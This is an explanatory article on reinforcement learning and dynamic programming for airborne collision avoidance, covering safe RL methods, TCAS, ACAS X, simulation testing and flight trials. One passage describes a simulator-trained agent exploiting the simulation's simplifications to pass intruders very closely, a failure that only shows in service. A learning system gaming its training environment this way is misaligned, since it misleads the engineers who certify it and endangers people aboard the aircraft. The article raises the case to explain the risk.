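# Reinforcement learning for autonomous aircraft collision avoidance: how the need for safety shapes the choice of algorithm

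## Collision avoidance, reinforcement learning and what safe learning means

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, works out whether a collision is likely and selects a manoeuvre to prevent it. On an airliner, the system advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre. An autonomous system has to detect, decide and manoeuvre without a pilot. One way to produce the decision rule for such a system is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its decisions by trial and error. But trial and error involves mistakes, and a mistake in this task can kill everyone aboard two aircraft. Some researchers have therefore argued that the task belongs to safe reinforcement learning, which deals with learning under safety requirements. Whether they are right depends a good deal on where the learning takes place and what "safe" has to cover.

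### The last of several layers

Collision avoidance is the final defence against a collision, used when earlier ones have failed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by engineers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, starts with strategic separation, which means designing airspace and flight plans so that aircraft seldom meet. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The next defence is tactical separation, which happens during the flight. Air traffic controllers issue instructions that keep aircraft apart, and in less structured airspace, such as the circuit around an airfield without a control tower, pilots look out for one another and remain well clear.

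If collision avoidance, the last layer, also fails, only chance keeps the aircraft from hitting each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets conditions for this layer in *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper on air traffic management. Collision avoidance must not depend on the equipment that provides separation, because a fault in that equipment may have brought the aircraft together. Planners also may not count collision avoidance towards the level of safety that separation has to reach.

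The ownship is the aircraft that the system controls or advises, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. The intruder may carry its own system. According to Katz and colleagues, most of a collision avoidance system's activity occurs in the final minute before an impending collision. The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) gives narrower figures for ACAS II, the class of equipment that airliners carry. A traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the intruder, comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach. A resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to make a particular manoeuvre, comes 15 to 35 seconds before it.

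These thresholds are times, not distances, according to UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the British aviation regulator's guidance for flight crews. No single distance would suit both high and low closing speeds. Two jets that meet head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover almost nine nautical miles in 35 seconds. A light aircraft overtaking another with a 20-knot advantage gains less than 1,200 feet in the same time.

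An earlier manoeuvre would give the ownship more room, but it would also interrupt controllers and pilots who may still resolve the conflict normally. ICAO requires the layers to be compatible, so separation that works correctly should not trigger collision avoidance. Predictions also get less accurate further ahead, because either aircraft may turn or level off. The system therefore acts late and has tens of seconds to work with. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains 625 feet in 25 seconds and 125 feet in five, less whatever height the aircraft loses in starting the climb.

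### Collisions, near misses and the risk ratio

Mid-air collisions between jet transports are now very rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so this rate means about one collision every nine years. The collision between a regional jet and a United States Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 was the first in nine years. General aviation, which covers private flying and most other flying outside the airlines and the military, has a much higher rate of about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours in the United States. Katz and colleagues attribute the gap to pilots' reliance on eyesight, dense traffic near airports and the scarcity of collision avoidance equipment in small cockpits.

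Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to judge a new system by waiting for them, so they count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead. An NMAC is an encounter close enough to count as a failure, commonly one in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Some experiments use their own distance, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. Counting NMACs also makes simulation simpler, because the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point.

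The usual measure of a system's benefit is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. Suppose 10,000 simulated encounters produce 200 NMACs when nobody manoeuvres and 10 when the ownship follows the system. The risk ratio is then 10/200, or 0.05. A system with a ratio well below 1 can still cause NMACs, because some of those 10 may be encounters that would have passed safely if the ownship had held its course.

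The ratio also depends on the encounters and on what the pilots do. Katz and colleagues report a simulation estimate that TCAS, the rule-based system in wide use today, cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. The *ACAS Safety Letter* gives a factor of 25 for two equipped aircraft whose pilots follow their advisories. If NMACs fall in the same proportion as collisions, the factors of 62 and 25 correspond to risk ratios of 0.016 and 0.04. Such a wide gap for nominally the same situation is a reason to compare risk ratios only when they come from the same set of encounters.

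### Why unneeded manoeuvres count as a cost

A system could reach a low risk ratio by manoeuvring whenever another aircraft appeared, but its frequent unnecessary manoeuvres would make it unacceptable to users. According to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, false alerts commonly occur when an aircraft correctly climbs or descends towards a cleared level close to that of another aircraft. The system predicts a collision even though levelling off would prevent it. Such alerts can reduce the system's safety benefit and complicate controllers' work. Katz and colleagues add that false alerts distract and tire pilots and lead them to distrust the advisories. This distrust may slow a pilot's response when an advisory is necessary.

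An autonomous aircraft has no pilot who could lose trust in the system, but an avoidance manoeuvre still takes the aircraft off the path that a controller expected and can bring it towards a third aircraft. The aircraft must then return to its flight path, and Katz and colleagues list doing this automatically, without causing further conflicts, among the problems that designers of unmanned aircraft have yet to solve. Any method for choosing manoeuvres therefore has to trade off preventing collisions against avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres.

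### An encounter as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such a trade-off is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents step-by-step decisions with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards or costs. In one encounter, for example, the ownship flies level and an intruder approaches head-on, slightly higher and 30 seconds away. Once a second, the system picks one of three actions: climb, descend or make no manoeuvre.

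The state holds what matters for the decision: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the time left until they are horizontally close. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action. For example, if the ownship descends, the altitude difference will probably grow, but the intruder may also start to descend. The model is a Markov process because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there.

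Rewards express what the designer wants. Let an NMAC earn −1,000, let an avoidance manoeuvre earn −1 when it starts, and let everything else earn 0. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An encounter lasts under a minute, so the discount factor γ can be 1. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Once the Q-values for the best policy are known, the best action in each state is the one with the highest Q-value.

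Suppose that holding level from the present state leads to an NMAC with probability 0.02, while descending reduces the probability to 0.001. The expected reward for holding level is 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20. The expected reward for descending is −2, made up of −1 for the manoeuvre and −1 for the remaining risk, so the best policy descends. If the intruder is much higher, holding level might carry a risk of only 0.0005, which a descent would remove. Holding level then has an expected reward of −0.5 and descending −1, so the best policy holds level. With these rewards, the best policy manoeuvres whenever doing so lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one in a thousand. If the designer raises the NMAC penalty to 10,000, the threshold drops to one in ten thousand and the aircraft manoeuvres more often. Real designs have the same structure. Katz and colleagues describe a large penalty for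 collisions and smaller penalties for advisories in ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, and warn that these numbers need careful tuning.

### How an agent learns, and why it must explore

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the best policy on a computer before any aircraft flies, as the designers of ACAS X did. Reinforcement learning extends to cases where the probabilities are unknown or the calculation is too large. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, distinguish model-based algorithms, which have or learn a model of the environment, from model-free algorithms, which improve the policy directly from experience. Q-learning is a basic model-free method. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

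Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If the agent rates holding level at −2 in some state, holds level, and an NMAC ends the encounter, then with α = 0.1 the estimate falls to −2 + 0.1 × (−1,000 + 2) = −101.8. From then on the agent will tend to avoid that action in that state, but it had to experience an NMAC to learn this. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table to represent the Q-values, or represents the policy itself with a network, so that experience in one encounter also changes decisions in similar ones.

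An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rated highest, it would never find out whether another was better. The common ε-greedy strategy takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. With ε = 0.1, three actions and 30 decisions per encounter, the agent will take at least one action other than the highest-rated in about 87% of encounters. Some of these actions are harmless and others fly the ownship at the intruder, but the random choice doesn't take this difference into account. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods also ignore the risk of actions.

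Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider reinforcement learning suitable wherever it is easier to evaluate behaviour than to generate the best behaviour directly. Collision avoidance fits this description, because a simulator can quickly check whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, whereas specifying the right manoeuvre for every encounter geometry is very hard. Razzaghi and colleagues expect learning to yield collision avoidance algorithms that adapt to a wide range of situations, though they also list certification among the unsolved problems. Katz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning avoids the need to divide the state space into a finite grid, but they call such techniques "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe.

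### Two families of safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divide the methods into those that change the objective the agent maximises and those that change how it explores.

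Expected return can hide danger, which is the reason for changing the objective. In the example, a policy that never manoeuvres and has an NMAC in one encounter in a thousand has an expected return of exactly −1. So does a policy that manoeuvres once in every encounter and never has an NMAC. Maximising expected return gives no basis for choosing between them, although an aviation authority would certainly prefer the second.

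One remedy is to judge each policy by its worst outcome. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a term common to both, and worst outcomes of 44 and 310. The ordinary objective selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher, while the worst-case objective selects the second. The drawback of the worst-case objective is that it is pessimistic. In the worst case an intruder always turns towards the ownship, so a policy built on that assumption would treat nearly every passing aircraft as a threat and make nuisance manoeuvres.

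A milder remedy is to subtract a measure of risk from the return, with a weight that the designer chooses. Variance is a popular measure but suits collision avoidance poorly, because a policy that collided in every encounter could have a return with no variance. García and Fernández make a similar point with a grid world in which a policy that heads straight for the dangerous states has no higher variance than one that heads straight for the goal. The probability of entering a dangerous state is a better measure, which for aircraft is the probability of an NMAC.

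The designer can also set a limit on risk instead of including safety in the reward sum, for instance by seeking the fewest manoeuvres that keep the NMAC probability below one in ten thousand. This is usually formulated as a constrained MDP, which maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost below a limit. In 2015 García and Fernández considered this the intuitive solution but judged many such problems computationally intractable. Four years later Ray and colleagues proposed constrained MDPs as the standard formalism for safe exploration and applied them with neural networks.

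Changing the objective does little for safety early in learning. García and Fernández observe that most methods in this family visit risky situations repeatedly until they estimate the risk well, and only then avoid them. An agent that must keep the NMAC probability below a limit, for example, still has to learn which actions cause NMACs.

Changing how the agent explores addresses that problem, chiefly by giving the agent knowledge it would otherwise have to gain by failing. Designers can start the agent from a policy that already works. The winner of the helicopter control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition did this by seeding its population of neural networks with copies of error-free teacher policies. Others have derived a policy from recorded demonstrations, which involves no exploration but leaves the agent without guidance in any state the teacher never visited. A teacher,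 either a person or a simple controller, can also stand by during learning and supply a safe action when the agent meets an unfamiliar state. However, most of these methods detect risk from the current state alone, and by then it may be too late to react, which is a serious problem for an aircraft with 15 seconds left. Risk-directed exploration uses a measure of risk to make dangerous actions less likely, but the agent has to learn that measure before it helps.

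Two later methods build on the idea of the watchful teacher. A shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A safety filter checks the action the agent has chosen and changes it if it would lead to an unsafe state. Unlike a new objective, both can keep working after learning has ended.

### Safety during learning and safety in service

García and Fernández's definition uses "and/or" to join safety during learning, which concerns the harm an agent does while it explores, with safety during deployment, which concerns the harm the resulting policy does in service. The two need separate treatment because an agent may crash ten thousand times in training and still learn an excellent policy, or may never crash in training and learn a policy that fails in the first unusual encounter. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring them separately. They record how well the final policy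 meets its constraints and the average safety cost over the whole of training.

Which requirement matters depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) wastes only some computing time, so designers can let the agent fail any number of times. If they then freeze the policy, so that it no longer changes once in service, only its behaviour in service can hurt anyone.

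Training on a real aircraft is dangerous because each exploratory action moves a real machine. Even ordinary flight tests are tightly restricted. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters in their two major developmental flight tests, and that such tests use only geometries in which the aircraft can keep a safe separation throughout. An agent that learns from NMACs would experience none in flights like these, and letting it explore without such limits would cause some, which would be unacceptably dangerous.

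An agent that kept learning in service would have to explore during real encounters, with passengers in the intruder and perhaps in the ownship, and it would have very few encounters to learn from. Its policy would also drift from the one engineers had tested, so the risk ratio measured before delivery would no longer describe the system in use.

### The claim and the doubt

In *Towards safe deep reinforcement learning for autonomous airborne collision avoidance systems* (2022), researchers at Cranfield University in Britain trained an agent to reach a waypoint in a simple two-dimensional simulation while avoiding other air traffic. They claimed that a collision avoidance system based on reinforcement learning is well suited to the safe reinforcement learning approach. One argument for this is that collision avoidance is safety-critical, its failures are irreversible, and there is no further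 layer of protection if it fails. An agent that only maximises expected return may accept rare disasters in exchange for fewer manoeuvres.

One objection is that simulation has already removed most of the danger of learning, and some of the strongest support for it comes from within the field. Ray and colleagues describe safety concerns in simulation as "minimal", and García and Fernández accept that the exploration strategy is "not so relevant" to safety if only the final policy has to be safe. Systems already in use do not learn in flight either. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, lists TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only collision avoidance systems mandated in Europe. TCAS II follows written rules, and ACAS Xa/Xo follows a table that its designers computed in advance. If a learned system were trained in a simulator and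 its policy frozen before flight, much of safe reinforcement learning would be guarding against harm during training, when the agent cannot hurt anybody.

Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that training would move out of simulators because the real world is hard to simulate, especially where people are involved. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of their test environments, called for algorithms that are "safe even while learning". This forecast looks doubtful for aircraft. The behaviour of human pilots and controllers is hard to predict, but designers can use radar recordings of real traffic to build an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters. The forecast is more plausible for new kinds of aircraft, because Katz and colleagues acknowledge that data on these may be too scarce and designers must rely on expert judgement.

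García and Fernández raise an objection that applies even if all training takes place in a simulator. What an agent learns there often fails to carry over to the real machine, because heavy optimisation exploits the simulation's simplifications. If simulated intruders never turn in the last ten seconds, an agent penalised for every manoeuvre will learn to pass them very closely, and no fault will show up in the simulator. The danger then arises in service instead of during training, and is harder to detect.

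Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how people read the "and/or". If safe reinforcement learning includes any reinforcement learning whose final policy must be safe, it covers collision avoidance almost by definition, and the claim is little help in choosing an algorithm. If the term means methods that keep the agent safe while it learns, the claim depends on there being a reason to train the agent outside a simulator. Only work on actual systems can show whether training with a safety constraint, a shield or a safety filter produces a safer frozen policy than training an ordinary agent and then verifying and testing its policy.

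## ACAS X: a policy computed before flight from a model of encounters

ACAS X gets its advisories from an MDP much like the one in the earlier example. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory specified how aircraft and pilots behave in close encounters and how heavily to penalize each outcome. A computer then calculated the best advisory for every state before the system flew, so no agent learned the policy by trial and error. The engineers chose this method because the hand-written rules of TCAS had become too complicated to improve.

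### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio once a second. The delay before each reply gives the intruder's range, and most replies also contain its altitude. As Kuchar and Drumm (2007) explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, TCAS then projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at their current speeds. The main quantity it calculates is tau, the range divided by the closing speed. An intruder five nautical miles away that closes at 600 knots has a tau of 30 seconds. If tau and the projected vertical separation are both too small, TCAS issues a resolution advisory.

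TCAS chooses the advisory in two stages. It first projects a climb and a descent and picks whichever gives more separation at the closest point of approach. Both projections assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute while the intruder flies straight on. TCAS then projects several advisories in the chosen direction and picks the weakest that still gives enough separation, for example 400 feet. In one of Kuchar and Drumm's examples, the ownship is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and only has to slow its descent to 500. If the intruder had been 100 feet higher, TCAS would have advised the pilot not to descend at all, and if it had been 200 feet higher, to climb.

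TCAS never advises a turn, because its measurements of the intruder's bearing are too inaccurate. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. TCAS can also strengthen or reverse an advisory as the encounter develops.

In simulations of European encounters, Kuchar and Drumm report a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both crews follow their advisories, which lies between the two estimates given earlier. The ratio rises to 0.23 if one of the pilots does not respond. Radar monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006 showed that only 13% of pilots' responses to climb advisories were as quick and as strong as TCAS assumes. A further 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the wrong direction, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the intruder and thought the manoeuvre unnecessary.

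On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. TCAS had told the Russian crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The freighter's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. A reversal of the TCAS instructions might have saved them. However, the Russian aircraft's unit had priority, and it kept projecting a climb that the crew was not flying. Until the last few seconds, its projections indicated that the aircraft would miss each other.

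European researchers proposed that TCAS should check whether the aircraft was following its advisory. Kuchar and Drumm tested the change on simulated encounters of this type. In the encounters where the change made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92%, and in 2% it caused an NMAC that the old rules would have avoided.

The other weakness of TCAS is its nuisance alerts. The Boston monitoring recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in about 190 days, or one every 116 flight hours, roughly ten times the rate around European airports. Kuchar and Drumm say the rate is higher partly because American controllers let pilots keep their own separation by eye in good weather. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos report that about half of American advisories over several years came from aircraft that were passing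 with an intended 500 feet of vertical separation. Another 12% came from approaches to parallel runways and 15% from airport traffic patterns.

TCAS's designers could not remove these alerts just by raising a threshold. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes a system with many hand-tuned parameters and with rules "whose justification has been lost". An attempt to correct one part of the logic had caused unexpected changes in others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) adds that the logic is hard to adapt to new kinds of surveillance data, such as the satellite-based positions that aircraft now broadcast.

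### A model in place of rules

The 2010 report proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, that engineers stop writing the logic by hand. Instead, they would model the sensors, pilots and aircraft, agree on what to penalise, and let a computer choose the advisories.

The model had to predict where the aircraft would go, and *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) distinguishes three ways to do this. A system can follow only the most likely path, as TCAS does, but it then needs many extra rules to cope with unlikely events. It can look for any possible path that ends in an NMAC, but this produces far too many alerts, the same drawback as the worst-case objective discussed earlier for safe reinforcement learning. Or it can weight every path by its probability, as ACAS X does.

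In the versions that give vertical advisories, the state has five parts, according to Katz and colleagues:

- the altitude of one aircraft relative to the other
- the ownship's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the advisory already in force
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The last of these keeps the problem small. A climb or descent hardly affects the horizontal motion, so one number can represent all of it. The horizontal versions instead describe range, bearing, relative heading and both speeds in full, and reduce the vertical motion to the time until vertical separation is lost.

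The actions are the available advisories, including no advisory. The transition probabilities cover the two largest unknowns, the intruder's vertical acceleration and the pilot's response delay. The intruder accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The pilot has a fixed chance of starting to respond in each second. If that chance is one in five, for example, the average delay is about five seconds, but one pilot in nine has still not responded after ten seconds, a possibility that TCAS's projection does not account for.

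Finally, the designers set the penalties, which are rewards with the sign changed, so the best policy is the one with the lowest expected total. Besides penalizing an NMAC and an advisory, they add small penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory, because pilots find changes of instruction confusing.

Designers adapt ACAS X to different aircraft and operations by changing the states, actions and costs. ACAS Xa is for airliners and issues the same vertical advisories as TCAS. ACAS Xo is for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones and ACAS Xr for helicopters and other rotorcraft. These last three also advise turns, to make up for the aircraft's weaker climb performance.

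### Working backwards from the collision

The calculation is called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost of each state is already known: high if the aircraft are in the same place and zero otherwise. It then moves back one step. For each state s and action a, it adds the cost of the action itself to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities:

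Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the transition probability, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The best action in each state is the one with the smallest Q. The calculation finds the costs for all the states at one step, then moves back a step, and continues until it reaches the start of the encounter.

A two-step example shows how this determines when to alert. Suppose a collision costs 1. At the last step, an ownship still on a collision course collides with probability 0.5 if the system does nothing and 0.1 if it alerts. If the system waits at the first step, there is a 10% chance that the ownship will still be on a collision course at the last step; otherwise the danger passes. If it alerts at the first step, the remaining collision risk is 0.002. The table gives the expected costs for two values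 of the alert cost.

| | Alert costs 0.01 | Alert costs 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Last step, do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last step, alert | 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105 |
| One step earlier, wait | 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 | 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.0105 |
| One step earlier, alert | 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012 | 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.007 |

At the last step, alerting is better in both columns, so the cost of waiting depends on the alert that would follow if the danger persisted. Waiting has a slightly lower cost than alerting early when the alert cost is 0.01 (0.011 against 0.012), but a higher one when the alert cost is 0.005 (0.0105 against 0.007). The two options are equal at an alert cost of about 0.0089.

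Waiting avoids nine in ten alerts, but it leaves a collision risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, five times the risk after an early alert. Each policy is optimal for its own costs. Dynamic programming guarantees the lowest expected cost under the model, but the policy's safety depends on the numbers the designers put in. For ACAS X, Katz and colleagues report 15 months of tuning, in which the team alternately tested and adjusted the logic.

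The real problem has as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that the calculation takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. The method doesn't have to list the possible trajectories, which outnumber the particles in the universe, because the cost of each state already accounts for everything that could follow from it.

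Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the best policy often delays the alert, because the intruder will probably drift above or below the ownship and an early advisory may point the wrong way and need reversing. In a simplified example with the ownship climbing at 1,500 feet per minute from just below the intruder, the best advisory is sometimes to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude, because it is too late to stop the climb and pass underneath.

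### From stored costs to an advisory

The onboard table holds the expected cost of every action in every state. Each second, the system looks up the current state and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If the state falls between grid points, the system interpolates.

However, the system can only estimate the state, because transponders round their altitudes and bearing measurements are poor. The tracking software therefore supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each. ACAS X looks up the cost of each action in every possible state and averages the costs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship with probability 0.6 and slightly below with probability 0.4. Suppose also that descending has a cost of 0.02 if the intruder is above and 0.30 if it is below, that climbing has the reverse, and that no advisory has a cost of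 0.03 in either case. The averages are 0.132 for descending, 0.188 for climbing and 0.03 for no advisory, so the system issues no advisory. If new measurements raise the probability that the intruder is above to 0.98, the average for descending falls to 0.0256 and the system advises a descent.

This method, known as QMDP, is fast but approximate. The stored costs were calculated as if the state were always known, so the 0.03 for no advisory is based on the system knowing exactly where the intruder is one second later. If the measurements remain poor, waiting is more dangerous than the table indicates.

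The system also adds some costs during the flight, such as a penalty on descend advisories near the ground. Coordination between aircraft works in the same way. One aircraft chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other puts a large cost on every climb. If there are several intruders, ACAS X calculates the cost of each action against each intruder separately, then picks the action whose worst cost is lowest. TCAS uses an additional set of rules for such cases.

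### Why the designers calculated the policy

ACAS X uses the same MDP, costs and Q-values as reinforcement learning, but obtains the Q-values differently. Q-learning needs experience of NMACs, whereas ACAS X calculates the Q-values using NMAC probabilities from the model. The calculation therefore has no exploration to make safe, and the finished table is used in service as a frozen policy. People still sometimes describe ACAS X as a learning system. For example, MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page by a computing centre in Massachusetts, attributes the system's advisories to machine learning.

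The designers could work this way because they had a usable model. Regulators had been collecting radar data on encounters for decades, aircraft obey well-known physics, and an advisory system has only a few actions. The approach also gave regulators something definite to examine. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that models built from operational data should be easy to justify to safety specialists. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos add that manufacturers can all receive the same table and write very little code, which reduces the chance of mistakes. The system can be updated by replacing the table, without changing the code.

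The 2010 report acknowledges a drawback of this approach. An engineer can read a TCAS rule and ask why it is there, but may not be able to make sense of millions of costs in a table. The people who certify the system must therefore trust the method that produced the table, as well as tests of the result.

The method also depends on a state with few variables, because each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. The table for ACAS Xu became so large that researchers have tried replacing it with neural networks.

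### Simulation against TCAS

Testing began with encounter models, which Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace back to the 1980s. Earlier models drew on 1,683 and 2,387 recorded encounters, and Lincoln Laboratory's drew on 427,367 from 134 radar sites. As Katz and colleagues explain, one statistical network in such a model generates the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, with realistic links between them, such as higher speeds at higher altitudes. Another generates the changes from one second to the next. If the aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model generates their paths together, because a controller's instructions to one affect the other.

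In the 2012 evaluation, Kochenderfer and colleagues used encounters from such a model and replayed more than 100,000 real ones in which TCAS had alerted. They added simulations of particular procedures, some of which deliberately included mistakes by pilots or controllers, and a set of very difficult encounters that went beyond anything in the radar data.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
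| Advisories with 500 feet of intended vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories with 1,000 feet of intended vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories on parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The article gives the reduction in risk as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The two risk ratios imply 46%, and the 54% looks like the share of the risk that remained. ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, and about half as many in the crowded airspace around New York. It therefore reduced both risk and nuisance alerts, which could not have been done by moving a single TCAS threshold.

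Its advisories were often gentler as well. In one encounter where two aircraft intended to level off 500 feet apart, TCAS issued an advisory to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed it to a climb two seconds later and then issued another to level off. ACAS X issued only one advisory, "Do not descend", and the crew probably did not intend to descend anyway.

These are early results from the system's own designers, and the final version changed after further tuning. They are also averages, and the 2010 report had already shown an encounter in which TCAS prevented an NMAC but an early version of the optimised logic did not. Katz and colleagues note that others in the aviation community often evaluate a collision avoidance system independently before the standards committees agree on it.

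### Using reinforcement learning to look for failures

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. If one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability. They can simulate dangerous encounters more often and correct the estimate afterwards, but then they need some idea of which encounters are dangerous.

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learning agent for this search. The agent controls what might go wrong around the ownship, such as the intruder's manoeuvres, but not the ownship itself, and it earns a reward when an NMAC occurs. Almost any system will fail if events are strange enough, so the reward must also favour likely events. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so adding a reward of log p for each step, where p is that step's probability, makes the total reward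 favour the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

NASA applied this method to a prototype of ACAS sXu in 2021. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two small drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. Their agent used deep reinforcement learning and had no knowledge of how the prototype worked inside. It found failures much more effectively than an earlier version of the method that used a tree search. The researchers then sorted the failures into categories that the developers could examine.

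Here an agent learns by causing as many collisions as it can. Because it never leaves the simulator, it can explore without constraint or danger to anyone. The search produces a list of weaknesses but no estimate of how often they will occur, and finding none does not prove that none exist. A guarantee requires formal methods, which consider every possible outcome under stated assumptions.

### What the flight tests could establish

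Besides the scripted flights, ACAS Xa went through a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States. Katz and colleagues report that the evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisories and tracking software.

The first flight test of ACAS Xr, in October 2023, is closer to the autonomous case, because the helicopter flew the resolution advisories automatically in about a dozen encounters. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes 33 planned encounters between two helicopters, one of which the team had to drop. There were no NMACs, and the pilots never overrode an advisory. However, the scripted paths kept the aircraft at least 0.1 nautical miles apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, or 0.2 nautical miles apart if they were at the same altitude, so they would not have had an NMAC even without manoeuvring.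 The test could show how the advisories behaved in flight with real sensors, but it provides little evidence about the risk ratio.

Some of ACAS Xr's behaviour was odd. In two encounters, it advised a climb, then a level-off before the pilots thought the aircraft were far enough apart, and then another climb. In another, it turned the helicopter through 122 degrees. The test conductor stopped one head-on encounter after ACAS Xr advised a descent and then a level-off while the intruder was still descending towards the ownship's altitude. The software that carried out the advisories, which was separate from ACAS Xr, once failed to stop a turn after the advisory had ended, and the pilot had to notice the error. An aircraft with no pilot aboard would need another way to catch it.

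### Approval, the Potomac collision and the 2026 flights

The FAA has issued a technical standard order for ACAS Xa and Xo, which sets the requirements that manufacturers' units must meet to be approved. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that American and European regulators have both acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. TCAS will remain in use alongside it for many years, so the two systems have to coordinate. Katz and colleagues think regulators took a significant step by accepting an optimised table, but expect neural networks to need new certification processes.

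The January 2025 collision over the Potomac in Washington drew attention to ACAS Xr because one of the two aircraft was a helicopter. At a National Transportation Safety Board hearing that July, Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, presented a simulation of the accident with a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter. The crew would have received a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision, much earlier than with airliner equipment. According to FlightGlobal, Suchy said the prototype significantly reduced the collision risk without any change to TCAS or ACAS Xa.

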